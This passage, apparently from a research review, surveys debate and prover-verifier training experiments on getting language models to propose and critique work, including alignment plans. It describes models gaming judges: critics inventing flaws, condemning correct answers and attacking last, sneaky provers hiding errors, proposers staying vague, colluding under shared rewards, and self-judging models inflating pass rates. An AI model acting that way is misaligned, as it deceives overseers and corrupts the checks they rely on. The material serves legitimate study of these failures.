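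Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. This is plausible for competition mathematics, where the judge can often redo the calculation. It is less reassuring for alignment plans, because a proposer might find it easier to hide a plan's gaps than to admit them. An instruction in a prompt is also a mild test, as the researchers acknowledge, because the model has no aims of its own to protect. A model that had acquired deceptive aims in earlier training might not give them up so readily.

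### Does the critic have to learn?

Arcadia Alignment's sampling experiment suggested that an ordinary critic might do as well as an optimised one. But Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In their preliminary runs with critics that did not learn, the proposer did no better than with no critic, or did worse. These runs are weak evidence for so strong a conclusion. The two findings are compatible, though, because Arcadia Alignment had allowed that a proposer in training might learn to exploit a fixed critic.

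A version of the game that allowed draws was no better. Two changes to the single-player baseline also failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better, and the proposer hacked it faster than before. In the other, the proposer had to write short numbered steps, which made its reasoning easier to check but lowered its peak accuracy and did not prevent hacking.

Kenton and colleagues then tested whether the critic would do better if they used the answer key to set its reward. The solutions came from a model that was no longer training. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly itself, but improved slowly when they rewarded it only if the judge reached the correct verdict. The critic could therefore learn to recognise a correct solution, but had trouble persuading the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes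 were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

This limits what a better critic can contribute. In the ordinary game, the critic has even less incentive to help the judge, because it gets no reward for defending a sound proposal.

### Better proposals from a fooled judge

In Wells and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the proposals improved even though the critic fooled the judge. Both players were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition questions. With this judge, training with a critic made the proposer more accurate than training without one, but less accurate than training on true answers. When the judge was also a copy of Qwen3-30B, the methods gave similar results.

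Meanwhile, both judges rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh language, often calling it an incomplete proof. In a version of the game where the critic spoke twice, with a rebuttal in between, it learned to agree with the proposal at first and attack it in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. The proposer presumably still learned because better solutions earned slightly more votes. These early results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the debate instructions than the baseline instructions.

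Kenton and colleagues blame the disagreement mainly on the difficulty of the task. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of these problems, and they were also easy to judge. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the players' reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time. Easy problems would also encourage the critic to be dishonest. If nine out of ten solutions are correct, an honest critic can win only one round in ten, and it has to attack correct solutions to win more.

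The critics' length limits and the judges' instructions probably also mattered. The Google DeepMind critic could write at most 150 words, while the other critic's 768 tokens left room for several hundred. Kenton and colleagues told their judges to rule only on the final answer, which made complaints about an incomplete proof irrelevant. The judges in the other experiment had to assess the whole proposal, so such complaints were relevant even when the answer was right.

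Speaking last cannot explain the difference by itself, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' simplest game. Once they weakened their own judge, it fell for bluffs much as the Llama judge did. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

In a game about alignment plans, as in the one that Wells and colleagues played, the judge would have to assess the whole proposal. The criticism "this plan is incomplete" is nearly always true. A judge could reasonably count that against a plan, but it would have to learn when an omission matters.

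### What depends on mathematics

Some of these findings should hold for conceptual questions because they concern the rewards and the judge's habits. A critic rewarded only for winning will stop conceding, whatever its instructions. Long critiques, capital letters and invented endorsements can work outside mathematics too, and if anything should work better where the judge has less to check them against. Kenton and colleagues expect that on subjective questions, sound reasoning will be much harder to distinguish from merely plausible reasoning.

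The judge's stability is less likely to carry over. In the published examples, the ordinary judge worked through the mathematics both to confirm the critic's claim about the cubic equation and to dismiss the objection about logarithms. A judge cannot use calculation to check an argument that a deception test will still work on a more capable model. The weakened judge could do little checking of its own, so it may be the better guide to such cases, and it accepted many of the critic's made-up claims.

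Some direct evidence on arguments in ordinary language comes from debates without training. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for true and false claims about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent. Their accuracy started low because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a mistaken view. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be due to chance. Most other settings with model judges showed no comparable gain. These claims still had true answers, and the rules forced one debater to defend a falsehood. But the results suggest that a model judge's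 success with mathematical critiques may not extend even to ordinary factual disputes.

Mathematics may have made the game harder in one respect. A solution can contain a bad step and still end with the right number, so finding the bad step was not enough to show that the answer was wrong, and the judge might have to solve the whole problem itself. But one serious flaw can settle whether an argument for a plan is sound, and a critic's job is to point out such flaws. The judge would still have to decide whether the flaw was serious.

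For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring progress with a stronger judge that takes no part in the training. Small models would play the game, and the stronger judge's verdicts would be treated as the correct answers. This could expose tricks that fool only the weaker judge. But if both judges favour the same kind of confident but empty plan, comparing their verdicts will not reveal the problem.

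## Training experiments in which labels or a checker anchor the game

Kenton and colleagues used an answer key only to measure what their players had learned. In other experiments, the rewards depend partly on an anchor, which is a source of correct verdicts outside the players, such as an answer key, a program or a set of expert labels. With an anchor, a player can fool its opponent and still lose. The protection this gives depends on which rewards the anchor affects and how much of the work it can check.

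### A small verifier that learns from an answer key

In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran their prover-verifier game on grade-school mathematics to get solutions that are easy to check, a property they call legibility. The prover came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier in their main run had about a thousandth of its computing power. The two never trained on the same problems.

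Each round of training has two phases, and both models start afresh each time.

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. The answer key supplies the labels, and the solutions come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover, in its helpful or sneaky role, learns from the verifier's scores. It gains reward if its solution scores above average and its answer suits the role, and loses reward otherwise.

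The next verifier trains on the sneaky prover's successes. In one late example, two people share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky prover adds up the areas correctly, but then divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps follow from that error, so it concludes that the job takes four gallons instead of three and that each person owes $100 instead of $75.

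In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that scored as well as correct ones. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers against the verifiers, and these took longer against verifiers from later rounds. They concede that their attacks were far from exhaustive.

A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and the solutions turned into padding. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If they are right, using copies of one model for every role is risky even when labels are available.

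Labels also show a verifier which solutions are wrong, but not why. When a different reward put the right kind of answer ahead of a high score, the helpful and sneaky provers soon adopted distinct styles. Kirchner and colleagues think the verifier could then do well by recognising the style, so it learned little about mathematics. A judge trained on labelled alignment arguments could take a similar shortcut, such as favouring arguments that sound cautious.

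### Legibility and its cost in accuracy

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions late in training were largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

With the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as the original model's, and many more of the solutions were correct. This finding rests on nearly 16,000 judgements. Writing for a small model therefore also helped hurried people, even though they played no part in the training. The evidence that people had more trouble with later sneaky solutions is much weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors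 saw the early rounds first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

The helpful prover was clearer but less accurate. Kim and Lee put its accuracy at about 60 per cent, against 80 per cent for the prover trained only on correctness. In their own experiment, they separated solving from explaining, and the loss almost disappeared. Their solver, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, answered 57.0 per cent of the test problems correctly. After a translator rewrote its solutions for a smaller verifier, the figure was 56.9 per cent, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. A prover that played the ordinary game answered 22.3 per cent correctly.

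The experiment shows that a translator can preserve an answer, but Kim and Lee did not test whether the translations make answers easier for people to check. They observed only that the translations generally became shorter and better organised. They also point out that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its poor score.

One variant of the OpenAI experiment used the answer key less. The prover had no assigned role and earned reward only for a high score from the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues trained it until its accuracy fell below 20 per cent, labelled the solutions it had produced, and trained a new verifier on them. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool. Developers could try something similar on conceptual questions by asking experts to label a sample of arguments between rounds. But the pilot study found no sign that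 people could judge this prover's solutions any better, and the researchers had used the answer key to decide when to stop each round.

### A critic that must name one checkable error

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the critic as an opponent but remove its power to persuade. The critic names one specific thing that is probably wrong with the proposal, and an external validator checks that one thing. The min-max formula still applies, with the validator's verdict replacing the judge's score. A false objection can lower a judge's score by persuading the judge, but the validator rules against a proposal only if it finds a fault. As long as the validator works, a false objection therefore doesn't count against the proposer.

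In one task, the proposer writes a short biography. The critic picks a sentence and states, in at most eight words, a claim from that sentence that it believes is false. The validator first confirms that the sentence makes this claim, then checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic scores 1 and the proposer 0. If it is true, the scores are reversed. The first check would have stopped the invented quotations that Kenton and colleagues saw when they weakened their judge.

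Training made the critic more precise. One biography stated that the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. The untrained critic disputed that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. The trained critic disputed the location of the prayer, explaining that it took place in a church hall.

Wu and colleagues compared this game with two other ways of training the same 8-billion-parameter model to write eight-sentence biographies.

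| Training | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Share correct | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65% | None |
| Reward from a fixed model, with no checking | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72% | None |
| Validator checks every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 87% | 438,949 |
| Validator checks the claim the critic names | 24.3 | 3.0 | 89% | 76,800 |

The main benefit over checking everything was that the amount of checking fell by a factor of 5.7. It fell by a factor of 4.4 for four-sentence biographies, so the saving grew with length. The small advantage in factual precision held up on average over three runs with a smaller model, and in a single test on medical topics.

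The critic did not improve the smaller model's accuracy without a working anchor. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the model's share of correct claims fell slightly, from 61.9 per cent at the start to 60.7 per cent.

### What a fixed critic teaches

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the critic needs to be trained, a question on which Arcadia Alignment had reached a different conclusion from Kenton and colleagues. With the smaller model, 82.5 per cent of the proposer's claims were correct when the critic was not trained, slightly more than the 81.7 per cent when it was. But the proposer achieved the higher share by writing less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct claims on average, compared with 21.6 when the critic was also trained and 19.6 before any training.

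The proposer in the invented min-max example also did best by leaving out details. An anchor doesn't remove this incentive, because a proposal can fail only on claims it makes and the reward gives no credit for saying more. When the critic kept learning, however, the proposer did not resort to leaving out details.

In the second task, the proposer writes a program and the critic supplies a test input. The validator runs the proposer's program and a reference program on that input and compares the outputs. One program was supposed to enlarge a drawing canvas but created a new blank one instead. The untrained critic tested it on an empty canvas, where the bug has no effect. The trained critic tested it on a canvas with four filled pixels, which the program erased.

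The better of the two code models raised its average score on several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a model trained on the dataset's own tests. The game needed 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million. With a fixed critic, the tests became minor variations on earlier ones, and the share that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent over three rounds. With a learning critic, that share stayed above 39 per cent.

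This supports Kenton and colleagues' view that the critic should be trained too, but training the critic improved the programs only slightly. On the HumanEval benchmark, the proposer scored 93.3 per cent with a learning critic and 92.1 per cent with a fixed one, a difference of two problems out of 164.

The anchor was imperfect here too, because a language model wrote the reference programs and Wu and colleagues kept those that passed the dataset's tests, some of which were faulty. The game still worked despite these errors, which is encouraging for anyone with an imperfect checker, but it did not work when the verdicts were random.

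### Checking the objection as well as the score

Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are closer to conceptual work, because there may be no final answer to check, so someone has to assess the reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to list the flaws in a proof and score it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has small errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The anchor is a set of proofs that mathematicians had scored on the same scale.

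At first, the critic's reward depended only on how close its score *s*′ came to the experts' score *s*:

reward = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

Suppose a proof omits one case, and the experts give it 0.5. A critic that also gives it 0.5 earns the full reward, whether it points out the missing case or overlooks it and complains about a sign error that doesn't exist. The critic has to report some flaw to justify a low score, and inventing one is easier than finding one. It could learn to guess the score from superficial signs, such as a very short proof, and make up the reasons.

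Shao and colleagues added a second check to prevent this. Mathematicians rated a sample of the critic's reports on whether the flaws were real and whether they justified the score, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to give such ratings. The critic's new reward is the old one multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so a critic that gives the right score but invents a flaw can receive no reward. The average rating of the critic's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both these ratings and the reward, so some of the rise may come from reports that it rates more highly without their being better.

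The proposer is also rewarded for honestly assessing its own proof. Its total reward is 0.76 times the critic's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a mark for the self-assessment. It gets 0 if it presents a fatally flawed proof as perfect, 0.24 if it describes the flaw accurately, and 1 if it writes a correct proof and says it is correct. Without this training, the model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the critic could easily find flaws.

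These rewards are not constant-sum. The critic gains nothing when a proof fails, so unlike the critic in Kenton and colleagues' game, it has no incentive to attack good proofs. Shao and colleagues could reward accuracy in both roles because they had expert labels to measure it against.

As the proofs improved, people took longer to find errors in them, so Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling. The critic examines each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on each reported flaw. The proof gets the lowest score that enough confirmed reports support, or full marks if no flaw is confirmed. Unclear cases are sent to experts or dropped from the dataset. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling, and they report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

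Mathematicians marked the finished system's best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human contestant scored 90. It needed extensive search, starting with 64 proofs per problem and checking each one 64 times. These results show that training with expert labels on prose can work very well, but they do not show how much the second check contributed.

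Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, found a different problem with a critic's reward. Their critic comments on a solution, a fixed model revises it, and the answer key determines whether the revision is right. When they rewarded the critic only for this outcome, it became either too timid, leading the model to keep wrong answers, or too aggressive, leading it to change right ones. They fixed this by first rewarding the critic for correctly stating whether the original answer was right. On the MATH problems, their critic then classified 82.8 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 69.3 per cent for the best alternative.

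### Planting errors for the critic to find

An error is easy to label if the trainer knows where it is. *SPC* (self-play critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a "sneaky generator" to replace one correct step of a mathematical solution with a wrong one. In one case, a solution correctly converts the binary number 1011001 to 1121 in base 4, and the generator changes the result to 11121. The critic reads the solution up to that step and judges whether the step is correct. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1. The critic also sees untouched steps, so it can't win by calling every step wrong.

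The altered step might be harmless, so the answer key is used as an anchor to rule this out. A third model, the solver, tries to finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. Chen and colleagues keep the pair only if the solver reaches the right answer in at least 75 per cent of attempts from the original step and in none from the altered one. The answer key can therefore be used to label individual steps, even though it contains no information about them.

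The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the errors, rose from 62.8 to 70.8 per cent in a preliminary stage that used human labels, then to 77.7 per cent over two rounds of play. The game therefore accounted for a little under half of the total gain.

The generator also depended on the anchor. When Chen and colleagues stopped penalising it for harmless changes, only 12.1 per cent of its altered steps hurt the solver's performance, compared with 25.4 per cent under the full rules.

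Training on lopsided games also did harm. After the first round, the generator fooled the critic only 13.2 per cent of the time, and training on games between these two cut the critic's accuracy from 76.8 to 72.0 per cent. Games between the same generator and an older, weaker critic were more even, and training on those raised accuracy to 77.7 per cent. A reliable checker therefore does not guarantee that the players learn something useful from each other.

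### What could replace the answer key

Conceptual questions have no answer key, but parts of an argument may still be externally checkable. The table pairs each anchor with its closest substitute.

| System | Anchor | Possible substitute | What the substitute leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier games (Kirchner and colleagues, Kim and Lee) | Answer key | A formalised sub-claim that a program can verify | Whether the formal version means the same as the original, and whether its assumptions are true |
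| RLAC (Wu and colleagues) | Wikipedia or a reference program | An experiment on the claim that the critic disputes | Whether the result holds for future models, and any claim no experiment can test |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao and colleagues) | Mathematicians' scores for proofs and for critiques | Expert ratings of arguments and objections | Mistakes that the experts share |
| Self-Play Critic (Chen and colleagues) | The solver's success rate, measured with an answer key | A flaw planted in an argument that experts accept | Flaws the argument already had, and kinds of flaw that nobody plants |

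The earlier plan to catch a deceptive model by comparing it with another company's model shows where these substitutes fall short. The proposer might argue that if each model gives a certain false answer on 1 per cent of tasks, independently of the other, both will give it on only one task in 10,000. A program can verify the arithmetic, but that does not address the critic's best objection, which is that the two models are not independent, perhaps because both companies use similar training methods.

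Researchers could test independence directly by training pairs of small models to deceive and counting how often they tell the same lie. The result would settle the question for those models, but researchers would still have to argue that far more capable models will behave the same way.

Experiments are also slow, but a critic that predicts their results might let training rely on fewer of them. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) describes a critic that assesses ideas for improving machine-learning systems. The critic's rewards alone remained a useful training signal when nobody ran the experiments. In the same work, a critic given a successful result could switch from dismissing the idea to describing a mechanism that would explain the success. The observed improvement doesn't confirm that mechanism, so an experimental result can't anchor the explanation, which is usually the part in dispute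 in a conceptual argument.

To plant a flaw, a model could delete the requirement that the two companies use separate data, and the critic would have to notice that the plan no longer works. The trainer knows what changed, but not whether the change matters, because another premise might make the requirement unnecessary or the original argument might already have been unsound. Chen and colleagues could check this by rerunning a solver, and their generator became much worse at making changes that mattered when its reward did not depend on the result. No similar test exists for an argument about future models, so experts would have to confirm the planted flaws. The critic might also learn to spot signs of editing instead of bad reasoning, as the verifier in the OpenAI experiment learned to recognise a style.

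Expert ratings cover more of the argument than the other substitutes. The meta-verifier's two questions are a good way to divide the work. The first is whether an objection describes something the argument really says, which is often easy to settle even for people who disagree about the conclusion. The second is whether the objection is serious enough to defeat the argument, which is a matter of judgement. Automated labelling would be riskier here than in mathematics. It gives a proof full marks when repeated checks find no real flaw, and a flawed alignment plan could get full marks because every copy of the critic has the same blind spot.

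Partial checks also reward vagueness, even more than in the biography experiment, because a proposer could avoid every claim that a program, an experiment or a reference work can settle. The designers would need to reward specific claims separately, or let a judge penalise proposals that lack them.

Some researchers replace the outside check with a model. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a model judge rewards the critic according to whether its critique targets a real weakness, whether the writer acts on it, and whether the text improves in the intended respect. These are sensible criteria for a critique of an alignment plan, but if the judge mistakes a more confident text for a better one, both the writer and the critic can gain reward from the error.

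## Collusion and mode collapse when the players have no outside check

Without known correct answers to check them against, a proposer and critic may learn to play badly together because it gets them more reward, or they may share the judge's mistakes, which then go undetected. Their play can also narrow to a few stock plans and objections.

### Rewards that both players can share

Whether the players have a reason to collude depends on how the designers divide the reward. Suppose the proposer is drafting the plan to catch a deceptive model by comparing its answers with those of another company's model. It knows that the companies must use separate data but leaves this out of its first draft. The critic objects, the proposer adds the requirement, and the judge accepts the repaired plan. The exchange looks productive, but the proposer could have written the final plan at the start.

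The table gives the rewards under two invented rules. Under the constant-sum rule, the proposer earns 1 if the final plan stands, and otherwise the critic earns 1. Under the repair rule, which is meant to encourage useful criticism, the critic earns 1 for each flaw the judge confirms, and the proposer earns 1 for a plan that stands, plus 0.5 for each successful repair.

| What happens | Constant-sum: proposer | Constant-sum: critic | Repair rule: proposer | Repair rule: critic |
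|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is sound from the start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The proposer plants a flaw, the critic reports it, the proposer repairs it | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| The plan has a flaw that the proposer cannot repair | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Constant-sum rewards always add up to 1, so the players can't both gain by colluding. A proposer that plants a flaw gains nothing and could lose the round if the repair fails, and a critic that ignores a real flaw gives up reward. Under the repair rule, both players gain from a planted flaw, and with two planted flaws they would earn 2 each. They can end up doing this without agreeing to it. If drafts with an easy gap happen to earn more than complete ones, training makes such drafts more common, and the critic learns to look for the easy gap first.

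Designers could give a repaired plan a lower reward than one the judge accepts unchanged, say 0.8 instead of 1. Planting a flaw would then lower the proposer's reward. But the proposer would have a reason to deny real flaws, because it would still earn 1 if it persuaded the judge that the plan was fine.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* uses a milder version of the repair rule. The critic earns reward when a writer improves a text by following its critique, so it benefits from drafts with room for improvement. The writer trains on the successful revisions, so its training does not obviously favor poor drafts.

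Designers sometimes add a shared reward because a strictly opposed game has gone wrong. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one small Llama model play both a task-setter, which wrote instructions, and a solver, which carried them out. (Researchers often call the task-setter a proposer, but it proposes questions, not answers.) A fixed reward model scored each answer, and the task-setter earned more when the solver scored less. In some runs the play degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most instructions in Python code, whether or not that helped.

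Kuba and colleagues stabilised the game by having the original model score the quality of each exchange out of seven and adding that score to both players' rewards. Training could then continue more or less indefinitely. They also applied the game to a model that, after training on ordinary data, already beat the original model 40.9 per cent of the time. Playing with strictly opposed rewards lowered this win rate to 40.0 per cent, while adding the shared quality score raised it to 43.1 per cent.

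The players also share a mark, so both gain when it rises, and none of its seven points is for accuracy. After 1,000 iterations, the task-setter was asking for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank. The solver's design put the water pressure at that depth at about 1,000 times the surface pressure, but the real figure is about 11 times. An exchange like this could still earn most of the points, which reward clear instructions, good organisation and a style the user will like.

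### What shared weights change

A model that plays both roles need not cooperate with itself, because the algorithm reinforces each turn according to the reward of the role that produced it. If a critique wins, the update makes similar critiques more likely and proposals like the one it beat less likely. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to attack its own safeguards and to defend them. They found it critical to normalise the rewards separately for each role, so that each attack or defence was compared only with others of the same kind.

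Giving every turn the sum of both rewards would be a mistake under either rule in the table. In the constant-sum game, the sum never changes, so the model would learn nothing. Under the repair rule, the sum is 2.5 with a planted flaw and 1 without one, so the incentive to collude is stronger than with separate rewards.

When the players share weights, the critic can predict the proposer's likely drafts and replies, a habit that training reinforces in one role can appear in the other, and both have the same gaps in their knowledge. Separate weights would not remove a bad incentive, though. Under the repair rule, two models from different companies would also gain from planted flaws.

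### Starting with models that do not collude

Google DeepMind's case for debate training assumes that the models do not start out so misaligned that they collude. Kenton and colleagues say they then train the models in a way that "locally precludes collusion". This relies on the incentives of a constant-sum game, where a slightly stronger attack earns the critic slightly more than a softer one, so each small step of training leads away from cooperation.

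Kenton and colleagues are more cautious about using debate for AI control, which means getting safe work out of models that may already be misaligned. Such models could easily collude to fool the judge, since they may have goals other than the reward. The researchers therefore recommend training models for debate first, and only then running occasional full debates during use to catch bad behaviour.

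Training reinforces only the attacks that a critic tries. A critic that already preferred to protect the proposer might never try a strong one, and the reward would not reveal this. The transcripts would show plan after plan surviving mild criticism, as they would if the plans were sound. Developers could tell the two cases apart only if they knew independently that some of the plans were bad.

### The same mistake without any agreement

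A critic can also miss a flaw because it does not recognise it. Suppose the proposer, the critic and the judge all learned from texts that treat models from different companies as independent. Without colluding, all three could overlook the possibility that similar training methods lead those models to tell the same lie. The transcript could look the same as one produced by collusion, but it would need a different remedy, because better rewards can remove a reason to collude without enabling a critic to recognise a flaw that no copy of it can recognise.

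Zhou's self-judging experiment, published in July 2026, measured shared blind spots of this kind. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each question, and Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The hidden check compared final answers with the dataset's key, which was not shown to the model or any judge and did not influence training.

The pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. If *a* is the model's accuracy, *t* the share of correct answers the judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers it accepts, then:

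pass rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Before training, the pass rate was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651, or about 0.72. The judge already accepted nearly every correct answer and accuracy did not improve, so the pass rate could rise much only if the judge accepted more wrong answers. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, *f*, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, rose from 0.65 to 0.91. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead, with the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's error rate barely changed.

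A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so it can overstate a model's accuracy, *a*, by at most 1 − *a*. If a model is right nine times in ten, its pass rate can be at most 10 percentage points too high. For Zhou's model with its reasoning suppressed, the possible overstatement was large. Nobody knows *a* for plans to align future models, but there is little reason to expect it to be high.

Zhou then showed the same answers to judges that had taken no part in the training.

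| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, when all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

The outside judges could not have colluded with the model, yet they accepted more of its mistakes too. After training, all three families accepted 255 wrong answers that they had not all accepted before, and 117 of these were on questions where no judge had been fooled earlier. The accepted mistakes were shorter on average than before, with a tidy layout and wrong arithmetic, and were not padded with flattery or filler.

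When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, self-judging inflated the pass rate in only three of five runs. A critic might have caught some of the errors, since Kenton and colleagues' critic reduced judge hacking despite sharing the proposer's weights. It would be less likely to catch an error caused by something the model does not know in any role.

Judges also accept wrong answers that nobody has optimised to mislead them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judge answers to questions involving images. Attaching an ordinary explanation to wrong answers lowered the judges' rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points on average, about as much as attaching a deliberately persuasive one (12.5 points). Of the answers judges had called "definitely incorrect" when shown alone, they accepted 36 to 39 per cent once a plausible explanation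 was added, compared with 10 per cent when the added text did not support the answer. Two of the strongest commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers after reading an explanation. Stronger judges may therefore resist this effect better, although four other commercial models did not.

### Making the judge answer first

In Zhou's experiments, a judge told to recompute each answer and reject it if unsure still accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted about 1 per cent. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its rate of wrong acceptances cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7 per cent here.

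In a stricter version, Zhou had the judge solve the problem without seeing the model's answer, then used its verdicts as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented inflation, but the model's accuracy stayed almost flat. The method also requires a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, solving the problem first helped larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of its own programs were wrong.

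A judge of alignment plans could likewise list what it thinks a good plan must handle before reading the proposal. But the guarantee depends on an exact comparison, and two good plans can differ, so the judge would have to decide whether a difference was an error. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work. A judge with the same blind spot as the proposer would also leave the same item off its list.

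### How play narrows

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's output even without collusion. Suppose one in ten of a proposer's plans is vague, and vague plans survive criticism slightly more often than specific ones. If each update raises the odds of writing a vague plan by 5 per cent, about 94 per cent of the proposer's plans will be vague after 100 updates.

As in the earlier min-max example, a plan with few details gives the critic little to attack. A proposer can go further and make its plan unfalsifiable, for example by adding that overseers will adjust any part that doesn't work, so that no scenario counts as a failure.

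A good critic would attack the vagueness, and a judge that took the objection seriously would correct the drift, but the critic is under similar pressure to find objections that apply to every plan, such as "a sufficiently capable model would find a way round this". If such an objection lowers every plan's score by the same amount, the critic is still rewarded, but the ranking of the plans does not change and the proposer learns nothing from losing.

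No published work appears to have measured either kind of drift on alignment plans. The closest measurements come from games in which one model sets tasks and another solves them. These games are also directly relevant to conceptual work, because well-posed alignment questions are scarce and developers may want a model to write more of them.

### Task-setters that narrow or stall

Short runs have gone well. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter model only a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model wrote a problem and attempted it several times. Each attempt earned a reward if it matched the most common answer, and the problem earned a reward if some but not all of the attempts agreed.

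Accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79 to 95 per cent, and on linear equations from 44 to 60. Rewarding correct formatting alone raised the starting scores to 83 and 55, which accounts for most of the gain in algebra but little of the gain in multiplication. Each trained score is the best a run reached in 100 steps, so it doesn't show whether the gain would have lasted. Training the task-setter added little, since the scores were 93 and 56 per cent when it was left untrained. Writing problems one at a time during training produced more variety than requesting 6,400 in advance, even though the advance prompt specified a range of difficulty.

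One published example shows how a vote can reward a mistake. The solver must calculate 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. It divides 384 by 104, gets about 3.69, keeps only the 3, and answers 235 instead of about 235.7. If most attempts drop the fraction, the vote rewards 235. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their method can correct an error the model makes consistently.

In longer runs, the task-setter's questions can become less varied. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which the task-setter earns most when the solver's attempts are evenly split. Between the first and second of five rounds, the task-setter settled on a narrow set of question templates. Standard measures of repeated wording missed this because the questions were still worded differently. By the last round, only 6 per cent of the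 larger task-setter's questions were of useful difficulty. The 8-billion-parameter solver's average on six mathematics tests rose only from 38.9 per cent before training to 39.4 after the last round, although a smaller solver's rose from 30.1 to 38.3.

The questions also got worse. Across runs, the task-setter's own answers were correct 56 to 81 per cent of the time in the first round but only about 32 to 39 per cent in the last. Dineen and colleagues explain that disagreement among the solver's attempts does not show whether a question is hard or badly posed. This signal would be even weaker on conceptual questions, where competent people routinely disagree. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that task-setters in fields without a checker will tend to choose tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rare but demanding ones, such as unusual logical paradoxes.

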